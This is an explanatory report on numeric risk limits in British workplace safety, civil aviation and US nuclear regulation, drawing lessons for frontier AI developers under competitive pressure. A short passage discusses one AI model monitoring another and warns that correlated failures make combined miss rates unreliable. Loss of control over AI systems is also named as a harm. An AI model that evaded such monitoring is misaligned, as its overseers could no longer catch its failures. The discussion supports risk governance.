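# Quantitative risk acceptance criteria for AI developers under time pressure

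## What a numeric limit on risk states

A risk acceptance criterion is a limit on how probable a harm of a given severity may be before an activity has to change or stop. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, chemical works and rocket launches have used such limits for decades, and engineers design to them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly work without them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that these companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a field that still mostly sets its limits by what a model can do. Whether probability limits could govern companies that compete hard and find stopping expensive depends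 first on what those limits specify.

### The four parts of a criterion

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. This limit has four parts: a harm (death), a permitted probability (1 in 10,000), a unit of exposure (a year) and someone who bears the risk (a member of the public). Changing the unit can change how much risk the same number allows. Airlines make tens of thousands of flights a day, so a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash per flight would allow several crashes a day.

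| Criterion | Harm | Permitted probability | Unit | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | Death | 1 in 1,000 | Year | One worker |
| HSE, public | Death | 1 in 10,000 | Year | One member of the public |
| HSE, major industrial site | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 | Year | Everyone within reach of the site |
| US aviation, as Koessler and colleagues cite it | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Flight hour | Those aboard |

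Industries commonly state risk limits per event, per demand, per hour or per year. A limit per event suits things that happen one at a time, such as a launch or a training run. A limit per demand suits a safety device that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as a relief valve, and caps how often the device fails when it is needed. Limits per hour or per year suit anything that runs continuously.

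The harm needs to be defined as carefully as the number. It can be the final injury, such as deaths or economic damage, or an event that might lead to it, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues point out that analysts can usually estimate the probability of the intermediate event more easily, but that deciding what probability is acceptable is harder for such an event.

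A limit can also apply to the total risk or only to an increase over some baseline, which is called marginal risk. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a developer sets a marginal limit by accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. The meaning of such a limit depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models as baselines. If every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest one, total risk can rise year after year without any company exceeding its limit.

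### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the probability that one person comes to harm. It depends on where that person is and for how long, not on how many others are there. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* explains that two operators working in the same spot each face the same individual risk as one operator would alone, although the risk to the group is higher. Individual risk includes every accident scenario that could harm the person, so an analyst who compares one scenario at a time with the limit will understate the risk.

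HSE usually calculates individual risk for a hypothetical person, such as the person most exposed or a healthy employee who works exactly forty hours a week. This prevents a company from meeting the limit by periodically replacing its employees, which would shorten each person's exposure without reducing the hazard.

Societal risk concerns how many people a single event may harm. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one in a million chance per year of dying because of it. Accidents could kill one resident at a time, about once a century, or a single explosion could kill all 10,000, once in a million years on average. Individual risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but few governments would treat the two cases alike.

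HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. The figure is based on a political decision about one place, a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the risk to the surrounding population, and ministers judged that risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE built its criterion on that judgment, using curves that plot the frequency of accidents killing N or more people against N. HSE warns that the criterion may not hold for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

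Koessler and colleagues discuss AI harms that include attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. All of these would affect many people at once. A limit on individual risk alone would not account for that scale, which is most of what makes these harms serious.

### Converting between units

Take an activity with a probability p of failure on each occasion. The chance of getting through one occasion safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent occasions is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

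1 − (1 − p)^n

which is close to n × p as long as n × p is small.

Suppose a regulator limits each of a country's 100 installations to a failure probability of 10^-4 per year. The chance that at least one installation fails in a given year is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. Over ten years it is about 9.5%, even though the limit looks strict to each operator. A regulator who wanted a combined limit of 10^-4 per year would have to treat it as a risk budget, a total to divide among the installations, and limit each one to about 10^-6 per year.

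The formula assumes that failures are independent. If all 100 installations share a hidden flaw and fail together, the chance of any failure drops back to 1 in 10,000 per year, but a failure then affects every site. The product n × p is an upper bound on the probability of at least one failure whether or not failures are independent, but it does not bound the size of the accident. AI models that share training methods or components could well be closer to the shared-flaw case than to independence.

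Two limits in different units can differ widely as numbers but allow nearly the same risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* is a forum post that collects limits from many industries. Its figures deserve some caution because a language model helped with the research. According to the post, IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, allows the lowest grade of device one failure in 10 demands if it acts no more than once a year, and one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours if it acts more often or continuously. These numbers differ by a factor of 10,000, but over a year of 8,760 hours the hourly limit allows a failure probability of 1 − (1 − 10^-5)^8760, or about 8.4%, which is close to one in 10.

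According to the same post, the European standard EN 1990 permits ordinary homes and offices a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million over one year and about 72 in a million over fifty. In a similar check, fifty years at the annual figure comes to about 64 in a million.

A limit on the risk per event doesn't cap the annual risk, because it doesn't restrict the number of events. If several AI developers each held every model release to a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and together made 50 releases a year, the annual chance of catastrophe would be about 0.5%. If they released twice as often, that chance would about double, even though every developer would still comply with the limit.

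### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

The simplest limit is a single line between permitted and forbidden risk, but many regulators draw two lines. HSE first developed its version for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended a public account of how the authorities judge such risks, and HSE responded in February 1988 with the first edition of its document on tolerability. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the 1992 edition defined three regions of risk, and the 2001 document extended the scheme to workplace hazards generally.

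In the unacceptable region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. This region begins at an individual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million per year for either group is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further action to reduce it, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies. The tolerable region lies between these limits. People tolerate risks there for the sake of the benefits, provided the risks are properly assessed, periodically reviewed and kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

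HSE justified the lower boundary of one in a million per year on the grounds that it adds very little to a person's chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. The worker limit came from the nuclear document, which proposed it as the highest risk that any substantial group of workers could tolerate for a large part of a working life.

HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and onshore fishing, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both less than a tenth of the worker limit. These are industry averages, and the most exposed workers surely ran higher risks. Still, when even the most dangerous trades average so far below the limit, day-to-day decisions about risk depend mainly on ALARP.

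The test for ALARP comes from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in Edwards v. National Coal Board, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose fifty workers each face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, and a new guard would halve it for twenty years. The guard would prevent 0.05 deaths on average, a benefit worth £50,000 at HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million for each death prevented. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would rule out a guard that costs £60,000, but under ALARP the company would very probably have to buy it. HSE, in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also has the company deduct its own savings, such as lower replacement costs, before it makes the comparison.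 How large a disproportion counts as gross remains open. HSE (2025), in a note it has since withdrawn, acknowledged that its guidelines do not define "gross".

Critics object to this vagueness, and some also blame ALARP for excessive caution. The British government has begun to respond. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the government, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes a Treasury statement that the government is taking forward all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. In a law firm's commentary, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP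 guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its framework.

HSE calls the numbers guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and never intended them as pass marks. It states on its website that the framework informs its own decisions and is not guidance for the companies it regulates. Industry still uses the figures widely, a practice that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. An AI company that adopted HSE's figure of 1 in 10,000 per year without ALARP would be adopting only the least demanding part of the scheme.

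### Capability thresholds and safety cases

AI developers have instead adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. A company might decide, for example, that once a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain protections. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities easier to evaluate than risk, which is the main attraction of these thresholds. But the same capability can go with very different levels of risk, depending on how many malicious actors there are, whether they can access the model and how well society has prepared. A threshold that ignores likelihood may therefore be too strict where other barriers would stop the harm, and too loose where those barriers have weakened.

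Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" to mean capability thresholds with no probability of harm attached. They reserve "risk thresholds" for limits on likelihood and severity, and use "risk acceptance criteria" as a broad term that covers capability thresholds and ALARP. In the following chapters, "risk acceptance criterion" means a limit on probability.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The criterion sets how safe a system must be, and the safety case is an attempt to show that a particular system meets it. An engineer can write a safety case without a numeric criterion, but what counts as "acceptably safe" is then purely a matter of judgment. A company can also write one just for show. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained that British nuclear safety cases had become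 a paper exercise for regulatory approval, and wanted them returned to the operators as documents for their own use.

### Decisions at an AI company, and the cost of waiting

A frontier AI developer trains a model in long runs, uses it internally, often to write software or help with research, and then releases it to customers or the public. Koessler and colleagues attribute much of the risk to a few "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Each stage suits a limit with a different unit. The limit could apply per run for training and per month or year for internal use. A unit for release is harder to choose because the decision is a single event, but the exposure lasts for as long as anyone can use the model.

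Companies make each of these decisions under time pressure. Idle chips cost money, and competitors may match a finished model that a company holds back for three months. Some work also has no clean stopping point. Customers build their own services on a released model, and a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies. HSE has faced this difficulty with older hazards. Where a danger is already widespread, as with asbestos in buildings, it treats a ban as an incomplete solution and also requires remedial work.

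HSE also considers the cost of stopping an activity when it sets a limit. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million per year. That is a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 at which it regards an imposed risk to the public as unacceptable. It reasons that refusing permission for new houses is cheap compared with making changes where houses already stand. The same reasoning favours deciding whether to allow an AI training run before it begins, when refusal costs least.

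Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to argue, once they have a risk estimate, that the result is acceptable, and that a limit fixed in advance can prevent this. This is a reason to choose the number early. But they also list the objection that a company that can no longer adjust the limit has a reason to produce an artificially low estimate.

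## Civil aviation and the one-in-a-billion limit per flight hour

Aircraft designers have worked to preset limits on the probability of failure since the 1960s, when Britain set them for Concorde. The best known allows a given catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so regulators have had to decide how to set such a limit and what evidence to accept that a design meets it.

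### The severity scale

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts faults by their effects. A "failure condition" is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, whatever combination of faults produced it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024) gives a permitted probability for each grade of severity.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Meaning in service |
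|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10^-3 | May happen once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10^-5 | May happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 10^-7 | May happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet |
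| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet |

Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100. Manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor conditions, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice meets the limit.

The figures are averages, calculated by dividing the probability of the failure condition on a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. Averaging could hide a danger that exists only during one phase, such as landing. For example, a fault with a probability of 5 in a billion per landing would average one in a billion per hour over a five-hour flight. In such cases the FAA applies the limit per flight, so the fault counts as 5 in a billion and exceeds the limit.

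The FAA also uses judgment in applying the limits. Because data on component failures are imprecise, it may accept a result up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. It regards a calculation that meets the limit as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. Section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", and the one-in-a-billion limit is one way of interpreting that phrase.

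### Where one in a billion came from

The number goes back to a rough calculation by the British Civil Aviation Authority. According to the FAA's account, the British regulator took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of such accidents. It concluded that all systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours:

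10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour

At first the regulator gave no number for an individual catastrophic failure condition. But adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft, to show that the total stayed below 10^-7, turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulator therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

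10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

This is a risk budget, divided equally because that was easy. The FAA adopted essentially the same values in 1982 and has kept them.

Sources disagree about the starting accident rate and which causes it covers. *AMJ 25.1309*, an earlier European text, also starts from one serious accident per million hours, but counts only operational and airframe-related causes. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-press article, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, from all causes. If a tenth of those are attributed to systems, their rate was four per 10 million hours, and the limit of one per 10 million required a fourfold improvement. In the official account, the limit only held systems to their existing accident rate. The official account deserves more weight, but the fourfold difference in starting figures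 shows how rough the derivation was.

The assumption of a hundred failure conditions matters just as much. An aircraft with a thousand, each exactly at the limit, would still meet the limit for each condition, but the total would be 10^-6 per hour, as much as the British regulator's estimate for severe accidents of every kind.

According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance over thirty years of suffering a failure that occurs at a rate of one in a billion per hour. That implies about 100 million flight hours in total. If a hundred failure conditions each occurred at the permitted rate, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures. The FAA says its numerical values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them because the safety aircraft achieve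 in service, under them and the other design rules together, has remained acceptable.

The calculation is based on the accident record and involves no direct judgment of what risk passengers would accept. HSE, by contrast, defended its figures by comparing them with other risks and with decisions ministers had made. Aviation could use its own record because aircraft had crashed often enough to give an accident rate. An AI developer that wanted to limit catastrophes in the same way would have no such rate, so it would have to justify the total risk budget on other grounds before dividing it.

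### What the numbers leave out

No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure condition. Concorde's designers already worked under this principle, and it is why the original standard gave no number for individual catastrophic conditions. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent of each other, the FAA counts them as a single failure, so the loss of two hydraulic pumps that share a power supply may count as one. The FAA also forbids manufacturers from using probabilistic methods to argue that a single failure is too implausible to consider.

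The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirements of section 25.1309(b), because evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine the relevant probabilities. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. AI regulators could do the same for harms whose probability they cannot estimate.

The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on errors by pilots or mechanics either. If a design relies on the crew to correct a fault, the manufacturer has to verify that a warning will appear and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. If the crew can recognise the warning and responding doesn't take excessive work, the analysis assumes they respond satisfactorily.

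If that assumption is wrong, the calculation can greatly understate the risk. When the manufacturer and regulator class a fault as major because a pilot can easily correct it, the permitted probability is 10^-5 per hour. If one crew in a hundred reacted too late and crashed, the fault would cause crashes at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit, even though the calculation would show compliance.

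Assigning a severity class takes judgment, and the class determines both the limit and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse the fault. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew does nothing or responds late. It also warns that conditions which look minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress called for an emphasis on clear documentation of certain technical details and failure modes, and of pilots' response times to them. The 2024 circular carries out that instruction. An AI company that classified a model's dangerous behaviour as minor because its staff would notice and intervene would likewise be assuming that people respond in time.

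### Software without a failure probability

Engineers can often measure how frequently metal parts wear out and crack. Software faults, by contrast, are present from the beginning, and a program fails whenever it receives an input that exposes one. Because inputs arrive more or less at random, a failure rate is still meaningful for software, but engineers can't choose that rate the way they can make a bracket stronger by making it thicker. Littlewood and Strigini add that software often does things no earlier system did, and that a small change of input can produce a completely different output. Engineers therefore can't assume that a program that works in two similar situations will also work in the situations between them.

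The aviation industry responded by regulating how companies write software. For simple systems, a manufacturer may be able to find design errors by testing everything. The FAA recognises that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems and accepts development assurance instead, in which the company defines its requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the finished system meets them. The rigour depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. A program that could contribute to a crash gets a more demanding development assurance level than one that could only inconvenience the crew, but neither level sets a permitted failure rate for the software.

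The reason once appeared in the industry's software standard. In a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, the committee behind the standard reported that it had tried to develop numerical requirements for software errors, but that no existing method gave figures trustworthy enough for certification. Littlewood and Strigini found the resulting position uncomfortable. As they read it, certification demanded a very low failure probability but accepted other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that a program met the demand.

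Standards in other industries differ. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding grade, although it states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Development assurance resembles the capability thresholds that many AI companies use. In both cases, the severity of the possible harm determines how much work the company must do, but neither provides an estimate of how likely the harm is once that work is done.

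### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to prove that a system's probability of failure on a ten-hour mission is no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure gives only a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

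A tester could also run the system for a while, see no failure and draw a conclusion from that. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much one can conclude. If the observer has no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program survives a further t hours after t0 hours without failure is

t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1% chance of failing within the next ten. The observer must see a billion hours without failure to expect, with even odds, a billion more. Classical methods, such as the "rule of three" for trials without a failure, generally give answers within a factor of ten of this. An observer can do better only by starting with strong grounds for confidence. In one example, an observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially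 believe, before testing starts, that the program meets the requirement.

Companies could try to gain that confidence by tracking how a program's reliability improves as they fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They fitted a curve to this improvement and extended it to the level required for a system that processes ten inputs per second. The program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

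The effort grows because testers find the most frequent bugs first. The remaining bugs cause errors less and less often, so fixing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. One such fault hardly matters to a single user, but a program with thousands of these faults, or with millions of copies in use, will still fail regularly. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

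A good record with earlier products is weak evidence that the next one will be reliable enough. If a company's method has produced n sufficiently reliable programs in n attempts, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh program still has about an 8% chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because the next program may differ from the previous ones in some important way and because few methods have a documented record.

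These results concern extremely low rates. Testing is more feasible for a limit of 10^-5 per hour, because a hundred copies accumulate 100,000 hours in about six weeks. In a set of tiered criteria, testing can therefore support the limits for less severe harms but not those for the most severe.

Faster computers have moved this boundary somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that companies could now simulate very long periods of operation. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the mechanism that judges each output is right. They still held that the requirements for some systems were far beyond what anyone could show before operation, but they denied others' claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much anyone can demonstrate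 depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can do.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and that doing so helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He concedes that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. But a company that only follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

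The conditions for such tests are harder to meet with AI models. Test results predict failures in service only if the test inputs resemble the real ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no way to transfer a reliability figure from one environment to another. People use a general-purpose model in settings its developer didn't foresee, and some deliberately search for inputs that make it misbehave.

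### Combining several programs

Engineers get very reliable hardware out of less reliable parts by duplicating the parts. The same idea for software is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. Butler and Finelli work through a case with three versions, each of which fails on one input in a million. The system runs once per second and fails if two versions are wrong at the same time. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a system failure within an hour is about

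3 × (10^-6)² × 3,600 ≈ 10^-8

Without independence, it could be anything up to about 1%. So nearly all of the apparent safety comes from the assumption.

The evidence is against the assumption that the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. An input that makes one team's program fail is likely to make another's fail too, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Using several versions did make the experimental systems more reliable, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would predict.

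A manufacturer also cannot test whether software versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If those failures were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of about 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, a tester could run the system for a hundred years and most likely never see a joint failure.

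The same caution applies to an AI developer that uses one model to watch another. If the developer claims that the model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and that the monitor misses one such case in 1,000, it cannot just multiply the two figures to get one in a million. Two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same cases.

Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept less reliable computers in critical roles or give up on proof by experiment, and found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini favoured designing the surrounding system so that safety depends less on the software. They mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers have to add separate safety mechanisms. In their 2011 article, they also recall the option of setting less strict requirements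 early in a system's operational life. That would make the decision openly political, a question of what risk people will accept, and engineers would no longer be tempted to stretch their evidence.

### Flying with faults

Aircraft in service are rarely in perfect condition, and grounding them for every fault would be expensive. The rules therefore allow some flights with broken equipment for a limited time. Nuclear regulators make similar allowances for reactors.

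A manufacturer may draw up a list of equipment that can be out of order in flight, with compensating precautions such as extra checks or operating restrictions. If one of these faults makes a hazardous or catastrophic condition more likely and the aircraft will make more than one flight before it is repaired, the FAA may require a limit on the number of flights or hours. The manufacturer proposes the limit and the FAA approves it.

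Suppose an aircraft flies 100,000 hours in its life, with a risk of one in a billion per hour from a given failure condition. Its lifetime risk from that condition is one in 10,000. If a broken part raises the hourly risk to one in a million, flying 100 hours before repair adds another one in 10,000, which doubles the lifetime risk in a thousandth of the flying time. Limiting how long the aircraft may fly with the fault therefore keeps the total risk under control, but passengers on those flights still bear a thousand times the usual hourly risk.

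Agreeing on the list in advance also means the airline doesn't have to decide what is tolerable under financial pressure. When a part fails an hour before departure, the airline loses money for every hour the aircraft stands idle. An AI developer could likewise decide before a training run which safeguards may be out of service during it, for how long, and with what restrictions on the model in the meantime.

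Faults that nobody has noticed are more difficult. A backup system can fail silently and leave the aircraft one further failure away from disaster. The FAA wants manufacturers to design out such latent failures wherever practical, and to limit the time that the rest can remain undetected. One way to comply is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, someone must check it at least every hundred hours. The remaining system may then fail at most about once in a million hours, because

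10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9

The limit on the backup is tighter when the remaining system is weaker. The FAA makes an exception when checking the backup often enough to meet the limit would require complicated work at the airport, because hurried mechanics may do more harm than good. The manufacturer must then keep the exposure time as short as it can.

This requirement took decades to enter American law. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that introduced it, acknowledges that the previous rules did not prevent certification of an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Design standards that did too little about hidden failures had already contributed to some accidents and incidents. Inspections for the most significant hidden failures were industry practice but not mandatory.

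Working groups set up in the 1990s produced inconsistent recommendations, but a group that began in 2006 delivered a common set in May 2010. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the new criteria in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024. The American rule also addresses a 1999 recommendation by accident investigators that future airliners have a reliably redundant system for moving the rudder. It applies to manufacturers seeking certification for new designs and requires the airlines that fly them to carry out the necessary inspections. AI companies replace their models within months, so a regulator that needed fourteen years to turn an agreed recommendation into a rule would be regulating models long out of use.

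Almost all the organisations that commented on the FAA's proposal asked the agency to bring it closer to the European rules. An aircraft maker that sells in both markets has to satisfy both authorities, so different standards would make it prove the safety of the same design twice. The FAA agreed and removed most of the substantive differences.

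## Nuclear power and annual limits on core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, had very few serious accidents to learn from when it began work on numeric safety goals in 1980, whereas British aviation regulators could use a record of crashes. Only one accident had melted much of an American power reactor's fuel, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which also prompted the industry to found its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC therefore began by judging how much risk a plant's neighbours should bear, and it has relied on calculations to show whether plants stay within that limit.

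### From 0.1% of background risk to one in 10,000

The NRC adopted its safety goals in August 1986. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC quantified these goals with two objectives. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

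The NRC thought 0.1% low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had asked for 1%. Industry guidance for new types of reactor, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, puts the objectives at 5 × 10^-7 per year for prompt death and 2 × 10^-6 per year for fatal cancer, which imply annual background risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the background figures date from the 1980s and nobody has updated them.

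To check a plant against these objectives, an analyst has to estimate the radiation dose each neighbour would receive in each accident, accounting for weather and evacuation. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considered it impractical to rely on the objectives alone for individual plants. The working limits therefore apply to two events that occur earlier in an accident. The first is core damage, in which the fuel loses its cooling and overheats severely, with a limit of 10^-4 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The second is a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, with a limit of 10^-5 per reactor-year.

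The limit of 10^-4 is older than the safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, traces it to a 1980 proposal by the advisory committee. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a plant did much better, given earthquakes, sabotage and the chance of several failures at once. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, reached the same number in 1981 by aiming for no more than one accident as serious as Three Mile Island in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. The NRC put the number in its 1982 and 1983 drafts, left it out of the final goals, and revived it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

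The NRC took longer to settle on a limit for releases. Its 1986 policy suggested that a large release should be rarer than 10^-6 per reactor-year, but did not define "large". The staff tried for several years to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. In 1997 the staff proposed a limit of 10^-5 for large early releases instead, because existing risk studies suggested that this would meet the objective for prompt deaths without being needlessly strict.

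The working limits can be checked against the health objectives by division. If large early releases occur at 10^-5 per year, a neighbour's risk of prompt death stays below 5 × 10^-7 as long as such a release would kill that person with a probability of less than 5%. For cancer, a core damage frequency of 10^-4 is low enough if core damage would give a neighbour fatal cancer with a probability of less than 2%. The two limits also fit together. If the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, fails in at most one core damage accident in ten, then

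10^-4 × 0.1 = 10^-5

The advisory committee favoured a separate limit on containment failure so that no plant could combine excellent core protection with a barely adequate containment building.

Neither health objective depends on how many people live near the plant or takes contaminated land into account. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much land contamination can matter to a society. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Commission had the option of exploring a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals, but it chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead. A developer that limited only the expected deaths from its AI models would likewise set no limit on economic damage.

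The goals do not bind any plant directly. The policy statement "was not a regulation", as the NRC puts it, although it shaped later guidance. In 1990 the Commission considered risk calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and said that the goals were not for deciding individual licences. The goals do affect what the NRC can demand of existing plants. Once a plant has what the NRC considers adequate protection, the NRC may require an improvement only if it increases safety substantially and justifies its cost. Reducing the frequency of core damage by 10^-4 per year clearly counts as substantial, but a plant already at 5 × 10^-5 per year cannot achieve a reduction that large. Under ALARP, by contrast, the operator would have to keep looking for improvements.

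### Finland, Japan and newer American reactors

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists targets for several countries and credits them to the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.

| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10^-4 | 10^-5 |
| Japan | 10^-4 | 10^-5 |
| Finland | 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-7 |

Finland's stated limits are ten times stricter for core damage and twenty times stricter for large releases. The second comparison is rough because countries can define a large release differently.

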